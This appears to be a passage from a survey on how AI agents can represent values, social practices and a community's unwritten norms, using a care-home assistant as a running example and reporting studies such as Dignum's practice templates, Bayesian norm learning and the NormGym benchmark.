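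Two people can interpret the same value differently, which can reverse a verdict. In an example from the thesis, one agent measures equality with the Gini index and believes that another uses the ratio of the lowest income to the highest. Suppose five people earn 10, 50, 50, 50 and 50. On the thesis's scale, these incomes score about 0.70 for equality with the Gini index and −0.60 with the ratio. Montes's agents can score a norm from another agent's point of view, using their beliefs about that agent's goals and information. The care-home assistant could use this to detect that the nurse takes autonomy to mean making an informed choice while the resident takes it to mean nobody knowing her business, but it couldn't determine from this who is right.

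Communities also differ in the behaviours they typically associate with a value. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which particular values mattered. The typical behaviours they described differed between countries in several meaningful ways. Yet in a second study, people could match behaviours to the right values even when the examples came only from another country. Country usually explains just 2–12% of the variation in how important people consider a value, so an agent that only asked people to rank abstract values might wrongly conclude that they agreed about what to do.

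Hanel and colleagues also cite a finding that people in Turkey valued equality as much as people in other European countries but supported gender equality less. In Turkey, valuing equality was even slightly negatively associated with supporting gender equality. A designer who assumed that anyone who values equality also values gender equality would misdescribe many people there.

Value pluralism is the problem that people hold different values, rank them differently and mean different things by them. Tzeng and Dignum argue that combining values across people is a question about what is right and how groups should decide, not just an optimisation problem. They add that a grounding can go out of date as society changes. Negotiation between agents wouldn't remove the difficulty because, as Montes acknowledges, unequal power could skew that too.

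### What outcomes leave out

Some people will object that a norm can be right or wrong regardless of its results. Suppose the assistant promises the resident secrecy, tells the nurse anyway, and the resident never finds out. The resident is well and content the next morning, so a score based only on the final state would not reflect the broken promise. Montes suggests that one could instead score every state along the way, which would help if one of the goals covered promises.

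Averages can also hide injustice. Under "report critical medicines only", the assistant overrules residents in 15% of cases. If all 20 residents miss pills equally often, the assistant could be overruling everyone occasionally or the same three people every time, and the autonomy score would be 0.7 in both cases. The home could instead score each resident separately and apply the threshold to the lowest score.

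Other norms matter because of what they express. Edelman and colleagues point out that people in a given setting show appreciation or respect by applauding a performance or bowing in greeting. If the care home's staff stopped knocking on doors but never walked in on anyone undressed, an outcome measure might show no loss. "The resident feels respected" could be added to the goals, but the agent would then have to know that knocking shows respect in this home.

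Designers can instead state directly which values each norm supports, as they do in some earlier systems for choosing norms. This can capture the view that breaking a promise is wrong in itself. But Montes objects that such systems don't justify the link between norm and value, which leaves the agent with something close to labels again. Scoring outcomes at least gives people something to check, so it seems the better starting point, provided the home can also rule out some acts regardless of their score.

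### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues want representations of values to include the reasons behind them. They call these thick models of value, and contrast them with plain text and with preference rankings, which record what someone chose but not why. For example, a ranking can't distinguish a person who puts career before family out of ambition from one who does so under social pressure.

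They also warn that values become distorted as they pass through institutions. A person's wish for meaningful connection becomes "engagement" to a recommendation system, "daily active users" to the company and "quarterly revenue" to the market. The autonomy goal in the reporting example has a similar weakness. It counts cases where the assistant overrules an objection, so a home whose residents were too intimidated to object would get a perfect score.

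Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to give values more structure:

- Restrict what counts as a value. For example, a value could be something people consider part of living well, as opposed to a means to something else. "Few complaints" would fail this test.
- Require a connection to real life, such as evidence that people accept the value as a justification for what they do.
- Test whether the value serves a basic function, for instance by remaining beneficial across many people and situations.
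- Require a new value to improve on an old one, by correcting an omission or reconciling a conflict. Respect for the person one is talking to, for example, can explain when honesty should come before tact.

A thick model of values offers a way to think about unjust norms. When a society turns against slavery, a preference model records only that people now want something different. A thick model could represent the change as progress, supported by principles such as universal dignity. The same reasoning could support a care-home resident who objects to a custom everyone else accepts, because her objection would count as a reason that needs an answer rather than as one preference outnumbered by others.

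The main case study is moral graph elicitation, a method by Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when making the choice, which moves the conversation away from slogans. Someone who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" might end up caring whether the girl can talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation, and the method combines these judgements into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

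That is encouraging evidence that people who disagree can accept a shared procedure. It is weaker evidence about unjust norms, because people can also agree that an unjust arrangement is fair, and the sample came from one country. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. A list of what people would pay attention to also isn't enough for the assistant to judge which of two reporting rules is better, but it could help the home choose and revise the goals used to score the rules. For each goal, the home might record who chose it, why it seemed a good expression of the value, and what would show that it no longer was.

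### How values shift with context in people and models

Context affects both what a value means and how important it is at a given moment. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) notes that the values active during a particular judgement respond to context and predict the resulting choice especially well. Its participants advised people facing real dilemmas and completed value questionnaires. Talking to language models temporarily shifted their priorities towards openness to change and self-enhancement, which serve personal interests. An assistant that discusses the skipped pill with the resident and then records her values may therefore be partly recording its own influence.

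Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared ten language models with 47 people in the United States, using 3,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Each option in a dilemma expressed one of Schwartz's values. The researchers built a profile of how often each model or person chose each value, then calculated the correlations between profiles, where 1 means two profiles rise and fall together perfectly. The correlations were 0.99 to 1.00 between models and −0.79 to 0.98 between people. Some of this difference arises because the human profiles are noisier, since each person answered about 107 questions and most models answered tens of thousands. The models' average profile matched the human average almost perfectly, so a model may represent people in general quite well but misjudge the individual it is working with.

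The models' choices depended on context: their profiles for dilemmas about relationships and ethics formed one cluster, and those for work, money and education formed another. Asking an agent what it values is a poor way to find out how it will act, because models' questionnaire answers about their values correlated only weakly with the values they chose in the dilemmas (0.32). The correlation was only slightly higher for people (0.41).

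In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 106 models survey questions in 625 contexts that combined different levels of economic pressure, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy. Descriptions of social norms significantly changed the models' answers on eight of Schwartz's ten values, and descriptions of hierarchy changed them on six. Answers on universalism and benevolence hardly changed. The models' answers also varied less than people's, and 11 of 21 representative models varied less than any national group in a survey of about 95,000 people. When models reasoned step by step before answering, they became 10–14% less responsive to economic pressure, norms and hierarchy, but 13% more responsive to risk.

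Some of this sensitivity is desirable, since a value can reasonably matter more in one place than in another. But it could be a problem for an agent meant to criticise norms. If telling the assistant how strongly the staff support a custom also makes it give autonomy less weight, it will rate the custom too highly. The survey results don't establish that this happens when agents act, especially since Huang and colleagues found only a weak link between professed values and choices. As a precaution, the care home could keep its goals and thresholds in a record outside the model, where a description of local custom can't change them. The model would still have to judge how far each outcome met the goals, so the home should test whether those judgements change when only the custom's popularity changes.

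## Combining roles, norms and values in one model: social practices

Suppose the care home has written its assistant's role record, its norms, and the goals that represent its values. At 9:55 p.m. the assistant is in the lounge with the resident, and the night nurse is due. The assistant can work out from these records what it may not do and how good a given outcome would be, but not what normally happens next, who is supposed to begin, or whether an empty corridor means the medication round is over or running late.

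Gürcan and Challenger (2026), in *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, argue that most agents built on language models have a similar weakness. These agents speak fluently but are only weakly grounded in roles, norms, intentions and context. As a foundation, Gürcan and Challenger propose a role definition written as a persona, a description of who the agent is. That would help the assistant talk as an assistant should, but its persona stays the same all evening, while people's expectations of it change when the night nurse arrives.

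Social practices, the shared routines that Cranefield and Dignum proposed for their care robot, roughly meet two of the assistant's needs. The assistant has to treat tonight's medication round and last Tuesday's as the same kind of event, although the nurse and some of the residents were different. It also has to represent what each participant expects during a round without listing every step, because the steps vary from round to round.

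### Social practices in sociology

Commuting, greeting and having breakfast are social practices. *Modelling Agents Endowed with Social Practices* (Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker, 2018) traces the idea to the philosophers Wittgenstein and Heidegger. The sociologist Anthony Giddens later used it to connect individuals with social structures, because a practice such as a meeting affects both the employee and the organisation.

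In the version most researchers now use, by Elizabeth Shove and colleagues, a practice links materials, meanings and competences. In driving, the material is the car, the meaning is transport, and the competence is the skill to drive. Early cars broke down so often that drivers also had to be able to repair them. This led people to associate driving with trades such as plumbing, which seemed masculine, and driving came to seem masculine too. The elements of a practice therefore affect one another, and listing them separately would not show this.

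A social practice is a looser set of expectations than a norm, which usually requires something specific, such as stopping at a red light. A practice need not be the most efficient way to coordinate. For example, people who enter a room with rows of chairs sit down to hear a talk, though they could just as well stand. In *Contextualized planning using social practices*, Dignum and Dignum proposed building an agent's whole deliberation around practices, instead of adding social considerations to a finished planner.

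### Filling in the template

Dignum turns the sociologists' three elements into a template with four parts: context, meaning, expectations and activities. His main example is a family taking the children to school. The right-hand column below shows the same template filled in with invented entries for the care home.

| Element | School run | Evening medication round |
|---|---|---|
| **Context** | | |
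| Roles | Parents, children, neighbours | Nurse on duty, night nurse, residents, assistant |
| Resources | Cars, bikes, coats, school bags | Trolley, pills, water, medicines record |
| Places and times | Home, school and the route, 8:00 to 8:30 | Lounge and bedrooms, 20:00 to 22:10 |
| **Meaning** | | |
| Purpose | The children are at school on time | Residents have been offered their medicines and the night nurse knows of any missed doses |
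| Values | Cycling promotes concern for others, driving promotes self-interest | Offering medicines promotes health, asking first promotes autonomy |
| Counts-as | Being on time counts as respecting the teacher | A report with no missed doses counts as saying there were none |
| **Expectations** | | |
| Norms | Everyone in the car wears a seatbelt | The nurse records refusals, the assistant reports missed doses |
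| Strategies | A parent checks the children's seatbelts | The nurse returns later to anyone who is asleep |
| Start | Breakfast is finished or it is 8:30 | It is 20:00 |
| End | The children are at school, after about 20 minutes | The night nurse has the full report |
| **Activities** | | |
| Possible actions | Drive, cycle, sing, fasten a seatbelt | Offer, take or refuse a pill, remind, record, report |
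| Competences | A parent can drive and knows where to park | The nurse can identify each pill |

The full template also lists the actors who fill the roles on a particular day, and affordances, the uses that objects allow. For example, a sweater can sometimes serve as a coat. The remaining element, the plan pattern, describes the order of events.

Because the context includes the agent's own role, an assistant that recognises the round can also look up its own part in it. *On the Pertinence of Social Practices for Social Robotics* gives this as one of the main arguments for the approach. In the care home, knowing its role would help keep the assistant from copying the nurse and handing out pills.

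Under "meaning", the purpose of an action is the effect it is done for. For example, a lecturer raises her hand so that the students stop talking, and the purpose is their silence, even though her hand also ends up in the air. Dignum adds that the purpose must be a common belief, so everyone present must believe it, believe that the others believe it, and so on. An action promotes a value if it leads to a state that is better by the standard of that value. The home would still need measurable goals to tell how much better the state is.

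Counts-as rules have the form "X counts as Y in context C". If raising her hand counts as starting the class, a lecturer who is obliged to start the class can do so by raising her hand. The pill rule could not represent the false impression that an incomplete report leaves. With the counts-as rule in the care-home column, the assistant can work out that finishing its report without mentioning the missed pill amounts to telling the nurse that nobody missed one.

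These rules are safe only for social facts. The home might decide that an empty pill cup counts as a dose taken, which settles what the nurse writes in the record. But the rule can't determine whether the resident swallowed the pill, because she could have tipped it into her handbag.

Norms and strategies create different kinds of expectations. Dignum uses a grammar by Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, in which a strategy states who does what and under what condition. A norm adds that they must, may or must not do it. Colleagues will be surprised if a nurse doesn't follow the strategy of returning to a sleeping resident, but they can also blame her if she breaks the norm of recording a refusal. An assistant that treated strategies as norms would report colleagues for harmless changes of habit.

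The template must be filled in carefully. Dignum's table sets the time of the school run as 8:00 to 8:30, but if breakfast overruns, the run starts at 8:30, when that period ends. The formal norms also have no deadlines, so an obligation is due the moment it takes effect. Dignum intends this treatment of norms as a placeholder for a fuller logic. A rule notation that has deadlines could express the home's ten-minute limit.

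### Landmarks

A plan pattern consists of landmarks, which are states that a plan must pass through. How the participants get from one landmark to the next is up to them. Dignum writes γφ for any sequence of actions γ whose purpose is to reach landmark φ. A semicolon means "then" and a plus sign means "or". The school run is

γ₁φ₁ ; ((γ₂φ₂ ; γ₃φ₃ ; γ₄φ₄) + γ₅φ₅)

First the children are ready with their bags (φ₁). Then either the car is at the school (φ₂), it is safely parked (φ₃) and the children are in school (φ₄), or a neighbour has driven them there (φ₅).

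Fred, the father, doesn't have to plan for everything his children might do while they get ready. He can assume they will fetch their bags, and he can check at the first landmark whether they have. The practice leaves open the route and the conversation in the car. If his car won't start, the landmark stays the same, so he looks for another object he can use to drive the children to school, such as his partner's car.

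The medication round could have three landmarks:

1. Every resident has been offered her medicines.
2. The record shows each dose as taken, refused or missed.
3. The night nurse knows about every missed dose.

On the evening the pill is skipped, the record may wrongly show that the dose was taken. The assistant has the correct information, so it can determine that the third landmark hasn't been reached, even if the nurse thinks the handover is over. The landmark doesn't specify who should tell the nurse, so the resident could do it herself.

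Dignum defines several properties that a useful practice should have. A practice is *feasible* if at least one sequence of actions leads from start to end through the plan pattern, and someone can perform each action. It is *normative* if the participants can also complete such a sequence without breaking any of the practice's norms. Suppose the home adds the norm that the assistant must keep confidential whatever a resident tells it. If the resident won't tell the nurse and nobody else knows, the round is still feasible that evening but no longer normative. A program could detect this before the handover, but it couldn't decide whether the norm or the landmark should take priority.

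Designers choose how much freedom to allow participants by setting more or fewer landmarks. When there are few, participants can do much as they like between one landmark and the next. A landmark after every action turns the practice into a fixed protocol, which Dignum thinks is good enough for software agents that deal only with each other in a stable environment.

### Checking the context first

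The template also affects how an agent searches its rules. In 2APL, a language for programming agents, a rule pairs a goal and a condition with a plan. The agent uses the first rule that applies. Dignum gives an agent two rules for the school run. If there was frost, it starts the car from an external power supply and then drives. Otherwise, it puts the children in the car and drives.

One frosty morning the cable won't attach. The first plan fails, so the agent moves to the second rule and loads the children into a car that won't start. The programmer can prevent this by adding "no frost" to the second rule, but then no rule applies and the agent stops, leaving the children at home.

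The problem is that each condition both selects the rule and ensures that the plan can work. Covering combinations of conditions also requires more rules, since five yes-or-no conditions have 32 combinations. Dignum proposes checking the context once, selecting the rules that belong to the active practice, and leaving in each rule only the conditions its plan needs. He accepts that a programmer could find some way to handle these cases in 2APL, so the benefit is a simpler design and a shorter search.

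### Scripts, cases and organisations

Older methods, such as scripts, also represent routine situations. A script is a stored sequence of events with slots to fill in. A script for going to work might specify driving. The social practice of going to work also includes the weather, the traffic and other means of transport, so in a snowstorm the agent can consider taking the train or staying at home. Scripts also don't record what the steps mean socially. An assistant that followed a script could remind a resident to take her pill at the right time, but it couldn't tell that a third reminder might count as nagging.

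In case-based reasoning, an agent finds the most similar past case, adapts its plan to fit and stores the result. Dignum objects that small differences between cases can matter a great deal. A past morning with the same weather, traffic and fuel is a poor guide if it was 8:30 then and is 8:50 now, because the family is now late. This objection is somewhat weaker now that a language model can easily work out that 8:50 means the family must hurry. Retrieved cases also improved GPT-4o's judgement of norms in the EgoNormia test.

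Formal models of organisations are the closest to models of social practices, because they also include roles and an expected flow of work. But they describe a structure imposed from above, and usually leave out places, times and objects. A practice grows out of repeated interactions, with no guarantee that people will follow it. In the care home, the medicines policy belongs to the formal organisation, while the way nurses actually do the round is a practice. Brahms, a system for simulating work, was designed around this difference between official procedures and what employees do. The assistant needs the policy to know who is responsible, and the practice to know what the night nurse will expect from it at ten o'clock.

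A language model may not need a template. In the theory of Leibo and colleagues, people act by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text, and so combine role and situation in one step. The theory links explicit norms to adaptation within the current context and implicit norms to long-term memory. A model trained on many descriptions of medication rounds could continue tonight's round in the same way. This is a plausible account of how a model learns routines. A written template still has the advantage that nurses and residents can read and correct it, and a separate program can check its landmarks.

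### Practices in belief-desire-intention agents

Cranefield and Dignum implemented social practices in a working program, using a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. In this common design, beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires are states it aims for, and intentions are the goals it has committed to, with plans for reaching them. The agent chooses from a library of ready-made plans.

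Their agent simulates the care robot. It has three plans for waking its patient, which it tries in order: talking to him, shaking him and opening the curtains. Talking doesn't wake him. Shaking does, but it leaves him in a bad mood, and he reads the newspaper with the robot for only 20 units of time. If daylight wakes him instead, he is in a good mood and reads for 40.

The researchers then added a practice called "morning routine". It applies before a certain hour if the robot is at the man's home and there are pills, coffee pods, a coffee machine and a newspaper subscription. Its landmarks are that he is awake, he has taken his pills, coffee is served, and he is mentally stimulated. He must be awake before the pills and the coffee, which can come in either order, and the newspaper comes last. For each landmark, the practice specifies an action and who performs it, such as the robot opening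 the curtains.

An extra program runs inside the agent every half second:

1. It finds the practices whose conditions all hold and selects one.
2. It suspends any intentions with the same goals as the landmarks, so that the robot doesn't pursue a goal twice.
3. For each landmark that is now due, it searches the robot's plans for one that includes the named action. The practice mentions making coffee but not serving it, for instance, and the robot's existing plan supplies the missing step.
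4. When a landmark is reached, it activates the next.

With the practice, the robot opened the curtains, and the patient stayed in a good mood and read for longer. This shows that the mechanism works, but not that practices improve care, because the researchers wrote both the routine and the simulated patient who responds well to it. Putting the curtain-opening plan first in the robot's list would also have avoided the shaking. Cranefield and Dignum left a comparison with agents that don't use practices to future work.

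In the code, the newspaper landmark becomes active only after the patient has taken his pills, and the robot suspends its own plans for stimulating him until then. A patient who refused his pills would therefore get no newspaper until the morning routine expired, which he might well see as a punishment. The paper doesn't discuss this consequence. Designers can avoid it by choosing landmarks that a legitimate refusal also satisfies, as "taken, refused or missed" does in the medication round.

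Choosing between practices is another weak point. If several apply, the program keeps the current one as long as its conditions hold, and otherwise takes the first on its list. An assistant built this way could continue a private conversation after the night nurse has arrived for her report.

### A human and a robot stacking blocks

A shared routine should also make planning faster. In *Planning for Human-Agent collaboration using Social Practices*, Miller, Dignum and Dignum (2018) tested this on a task in which a human and a robot build a tower of four cubes and put a pyramid on top. Each can pick up, stack or hand over a block, steady the tower, or ask the other to do something.

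The researchers represented norms as costs. They split each action that a norm covers into two versions, one that complies and one that violates the norm at an extra cost, and the planner looked for the plan with the lowest total cost. One norm was to take turns, and another was that the human places the pyramid, which gives the person the sense of achievement. A robot that plans like this will break a norm whenever complying would add more to the plan's cost than the penalty does. That may be acceptable for placing a pyramid, but a care home would not want its assistant to treat a resident's privacy this way.

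They also tried a landmark that required taking all the stacked blocks apart before building anything. People often simplify such tasks this way, even if some blocks are already in the right place.

The planner was faster with these practices than when it planned for every contingency. Taking turns divides the options at each choice point by the number of agents, so two agents have about a thousand times fewer sequences to consider over ten choice points. The unstacking landmark also sped up planning, but it often made the plans longer because the robot took apart blocks it could have left alone. The experiments involved no people, so they did not test the suggestion that people would find such a robot more acceptable.

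*Generating Pattern-Based Conventions for Predictable Planning in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lohrmann, Stull and colleagues, 2023) gives some support for the social practices approach. The robots in the study ordered tasks in patterns that people could easily identify and predict. This significantly improved team dynamics and people's perceptions of the robot, compared with robots that followed traditionally "optimal" plans. The patterns also worked better than ones the researchers had not optimised, so regularity alone isn't enough. But a pattern in the order of tasks is only one part of a practice, and the result doesn't show that adding roles, norms and values would help further.

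### Software teams as normative systems

In *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025) propose applying some of the same ideas to office work. They imagine a team in 2035 with a few human developers and tens or hundreds of AI agents. Each agent combines a language model with beliefs, desires, intentions and a memory, and norms regulate how the team works together.

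The agents would check their compliance with norms at three points. An agent whose goal involves storing what users type would detect that this breaks a privacy norm, and drop or revise the goal. When choosing a plan, it would reject one that writes secret access keys into the code. If a misconfigured tool still logged users' internet addresses by accident, a monitor would detect the violation and delete the data.

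Dam and colleagues argue that human teams rely on implicit expectations that don't carry over to mixed teams, so they want explicit commitments. C(x, y, r, u) means that x commits to y to bring about u if r happens. If the team leader tells the coding agent "I'll review the pull request in the next 24 hours", a language model turns this into

C(TeamLead, CodingAgent, PR_Submitted, Review_Within_24h)

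where a pull request is a proposed change to the code. If someone breaks a commitment, a second one takes effect, such as passing the work to someone else or to a human reviewer. Translating speech in this way gives the language model the delicate job of deciding which casual remarks are promises.

In one of their norms, the "subject" is the agent that expects a test and the "object" is the agent that must run it. Singh uses the two words the other way round, so software that applied his definitions to this norm would give the duty to the wrong agent.

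Nobody has yet tested the proposal as a way of running a team. Dam and colleagues have built the core of the individual agent, but they still plan to add the reasoning about norms, run experiments with several agents and conduct studies with professional developers. The design also covers less than a social practice does. It has roles and norms, but it includes values only as reasons for particular norms and has no equivalent of landmarks or counts-as rules.

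### Given, fixed and shared

Dignum assumes for simplicity that practices are given and fixed, so somebody has to write them down. He reports that this is fairly easy because people can describe their practices precisely when asked. That may be optimistic, since the staff of a care home might describe the medicines policy instead of what they do on a busy night. Brahms was built to capture this difference between policy and practice.

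Practices also change. *Simulating Human Routines* (Mercuur, 2021) describes simulations in which a vegetarian week at a familiar place broke some agents' habit of eating meat, and the new habit then influenced meals at home. Under Dignum's definition, every instance of a practice must have the same plan pattern, norms and strategies. If the night staff began to require reports only for critical medicines, their round would formally be a new practice, and an assistant with the old template would keep giving unwanted reports. Dignum suggests adding probabilities, so that the ways of performing a practice that succeed most often become the most expected.

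The assumption that practices are shared is the hardest to defend. In the formal model, everyone involved in an active practice has a common belief that it is active. But the resident may think she is still confiding in the assistant when the nurse has already begun the handover. The formal rule for choosing between contexts doesn't help, because it picks the most specific one, and neither a private talk nor a handover is a special case of the other. The assistant could create the common belief by saying aloud that the nurse has come for the handover.

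People can agree on which practice they are taking part in but understand it differently. Mercuur and colleagues give the example of two people who share many beliefs about commuting, though one associates driving with efficiency and the other with fun. Similarly, a nurse may see the medication round as a safety check, while the resident may see it as the one time in the evening when somebody sits down with her.

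An assistant could also make a loose practice too rigid, as *Robot Rulez!?* warns social robots may do. If the assistant prompted the nurse whenever a landmark was late, she might stop lingering with residents who want to talk. The evidence so far can't show how likely this is, because it comes mostly from simulations and small demonstrations. For example, a project by the European research network Humane-AI-Net used a Pepper robot in a simple scenario to explore the practical obstacles. It is still unknown whether practices help a real team over months of work.

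## Learning a community's unwritten norms

The staff of a care home can usually describe their medication round if asked. They are less likely to think of telling a new assistant that the armchair by the lounge window is, in practice, reserved for one resident, because they have known it for years. If the assistant shows a visitor to that chair, it will cause offence without breaking any rule in its records.

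Avoiding such mistakes takes normative competence, the ability to find out which norms a community enforces and to adjust one's behaviour to them. A language model's training on text is some help, since the model has probably learned that people get attached to a favourite chair. But it can't learn from text whose favourite a particular chair is, and text also goes out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that an agent trained on children's stories from even ten years ago could learn parenting norms that have since gone out of fashion.

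### Where the evidence comes from

Malle and colleagues write that people learn norms from instructions, other people's behaviour, the consequences of that behaviour, and approval or disapproval.

Instructions are the most direct evidence of a community's norms, but they are rare. Few laws are on public display, and people may state norms aloud even less often. Instructions also leave many cases open. For example, "Keep the window chair free" doesn't settle whether the resident's daughter may sit there while she waits.

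Behaviour is easier to observe. A newcomer to a cafeteria can watch whether other people clear their own trays. But people may all do something simply because they want to, such as putting milk in their coffee. One clue that a norm is involved is uniformity. On a hot day at the beach, people queue for ice cream in much the same way, which suggests a norm, but they eat it in different ways. An observer also has to know people's roles. Otherwise, an agent watching a classroom would conclude that the teacher keeps breaking the norms that the students follow.

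Prohibitions are even harder to learn, because people who obey them usually leave nothing to observe. If nurses never discuss a resident's medicines at the dinner table, an artificial assistant can't tell whether the subject is forbidden or never came up.

The consequences of people's behavior can help an agent infer norms. If people pass up something they would like, or take trouble that benefits others, a norm is a likely explanation. Everyone at an ice-cream stand would rather be served immediately, so their waiting suggests a norm. If the best chair in a room is left empty, that also suggests a norm.

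Disapproval is the clearest evidence of a prohibition, and its strength indicates how strongly the community demands compliance. Approval is much less useful, because people rarely praise each other for ordinary compliance, such as standing in a queue. But Malle and colleagues point out that disapproval is rare in well-behaved communities, which are where one would want an agent to learn.

Disapproval can also be subtle. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) distinguishes sanctions from explicit messages and hints. In its example, a woman with symptoms of COVID-19 goes to a café. One customer reports her to the authorities, another warns her that she could be sent into quarantine, and a third turns cold toward her. In a simulated pandemic with 100 agents, norms became established faster when the agents could learn from hints as well as sanctions. However, the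 simulated agents were always honest and could interpret one another's signals, while a real person might mistake unrelated coldness for disapproval.

A newly installed assistant is at particular risk of misreading people's reactions. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that people tend to feel uneasy about unfamiliar behaviour and so become less friendly towards whoever is doing it. Almost everything the assistant does is unfamiliar at first, so a frown may mean only that nobody has seen such behaviour before. The rules for expressing disapproval also differ substantially between societies, according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, so an agent may have to learn how a community expresses disapproval before it can learn from that disapproval.

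### Is the window chair reserved?

Bayes' rule, which the assistant used to recognise a handover, can also combine evidence about a norm. The numbers here are illustrative. Before watching anyone, the assistant gives a probability of 0.1 to the rule that only one resident may use the window chair. Over an afternoon, ten other people look for a seat and pass the chair by. If the rule exists, each of them passes it with probability 0.98. If there is no rule, each still passes it with probability 0.8, because there are other chairs. The probability of the rule becomes

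(0.1 × 0.98¹⁰) ÷ (0.1 × 0.98¹⁰ + 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.46.

Ten people out of ten have behaved as the rule requires, and the assistant still thinks it slightly more likely that there is no rule. Then a first-time visitor sits in the chair, and a resident tells him off. Suppose that this happens to 90% of such visitors if the chair is reserved and 2% if it isn't. The probability rises to

(0.46 × 0.9) ÷ (0.46 × 0.9 + 0.54 × 0.02) ≈ 0.97.

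With these numbers, a single rebuke is worth about as much as 19 people walking past.

The ten observations are stronger evidence when the chair is more tempting. If it stood in a draught, so that 95% of people would avoid it anyway, the same observations would raise the probability only from 0.1 to 0.13.

The rebuke may also have another explanation. If the resident who objected snaps at one visitor in ten wherever they sit, the final probability of the rule is 0.88. The result depends on who sat down, too. A first-time visitor can't know the rule, so his sitting there isn't evidence for or against it. If a long-standing resident had taken the chair, that would have been evidence against the rule, and the rebuke would have brought the probability back up to only 0.79.

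The assistant doesn't have to be certain that a norm exists before acting on it. With a confidence of 0.46, it can already send visitors to another chair, because a needless detour barely inconveniences them. It would need much stronger evidence to follow a supposed norm against disturbing the nurse after midnight, because following that norm by mistake could leave a resident without help.

### Learning many rules at once

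*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to 68 possible rules at once. Its agents collect apples in a computer game, and the apples grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents follow five norms. One forbids taking apples from another agent's territory. Another requires agents in the cleaner role to clean the river within 20 steps of it becoming more than 30% dirty.

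A newcomer watches the community's members, assuming that they all know the norms and otherwise pursue their own interests. For each possible rule, it uses a planner to work out how an agent that obeyed the rule would probably act, then uses Bayes' theorem to update the rule's probability from what the members actually did. If a member walks round a tempting apple, a rule against taking it becomes more likely, just as people passing up a comfortable chair suggests a rule against sitting in it. In 2019 Malle and colleagues wrote that no existing algorithm could use what people give up by complying, but this method does, at least in a simple world where everyone wants apples.

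The newcomer learned most of the five norms within 300 steps, even though nobody in the experiment punished anyone. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps that methods without a model of the world need to learn habits from reward and punishment.

The newcomer also learned many rules that weren't real norms. By the end, it had learned an average of 83% of the real norms with at least 95% confidence, but real norms made up only 32% of the rules it held with that confidence. Some of the extra rules were harmless because real norms already implied them. For example, anyone who must clean the river when it is 30% dirty must also clean it when it is 40% dirty. Other rules came from gaps in what the newcomer observed. Because the cleaners did their job, it never saw agents moving about when the river was more than 55% dirty, and it inferred that moving was then forbidden.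 Similarly, an assistant installed in November might see nobody open the garden door all winter and infer that residents aren't allowed to.

The newcomer made the opposite mistake with a norm that was hard to keep. Farmers were supposed to pay their cleaner in apples, but they had to run after the cleaner to do it. The newcomer often took failed attempts as a sign that no norm existed, so its belief in this norm averaged only 0.4. An assistant could similarly conclude that nurses aren't expected to keep their records up to date because they fall behind on a busy night.

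Learners also get less evidence about duties attached to a role. In another experiment, agents had limited lifespans, and untaught newcomers replaced those that died. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, because every agent demonstrated it. Obligations could die out even with lifespans of 600 steps, because agents could learn them only from the few others in the same role and often abandoned them partway through, since they reconsidered every ten steps which norms to follow. The first of these problems also arises in a home with one night nurse, because the assistant can learn her duties only from her.

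Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also put three learning agents together with no established norms. The agents watched one another, tried out possible rules, and came to agree on a set of norms, many of which served no purpose. Several assistants working in the same care home might therefore end up following norms that no person had chosen.

### Silly rules

Human communities have many purposeless norms too, such as dress codes. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls these "silly rules".

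They argue that silly rules make a community easier to understand. Members need to know whether the group still enforces its important rules, such as those on sharing resources, but they may rarely see these tested. A silly rule, such as a dress code, gives them a chance to find out every day. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) describes a simulation by the same researchers in which members became less confident that their group would enforce its important rules. Groups with silly rules that were easy enough to follow were better at keeping their members. The 2020 paper then extends the idea to agents that learn by trial and error.

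Silly rules are also useful for testing language models. If a model knocks before entering a room, it may just be repeating a custom that is common in its training text. If it discovers that people in one café may move only on even-numbered turns, it must have learned the rule there. But an arbitrary rule lacks clues that an agent would normally have. For example, an assistant can guess that residents want quiet at night because it knows what quiet is for. Scores on silly rules may therefore underestimate how well an agent would learn norms that have an obvious purpose, but they fairly measure how it would do with an arbitrary norm like the window chair.

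### NormGym

The benchmark *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether models can learn such rules from a community. It puts a model into a simulated café with several other characters and gives it a simple task, such as taking a seat and then leaving. The café has one hidden norm, drawn from a set of 50. One norm requires everybody to leave by the left-hand door. Others require the queue to zigzag or people in orange shirts to sit in a particular corner.

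Any character can break the norm, but a red X visible to everyone then appears on the offender for one turn. At least one of the other characters doesn't know the norm, so the newcomer has violations to learn from. The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café and writes down its current guess about the norm as it goes. The researchers then freeze the guess and test the model in new episodes, where the shortest route to the goal always breaks the norm. The model succeeds only if it completes the task without any violations.

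| Who was tested | Success in the same café | Success in a new place | Task completion in the same café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

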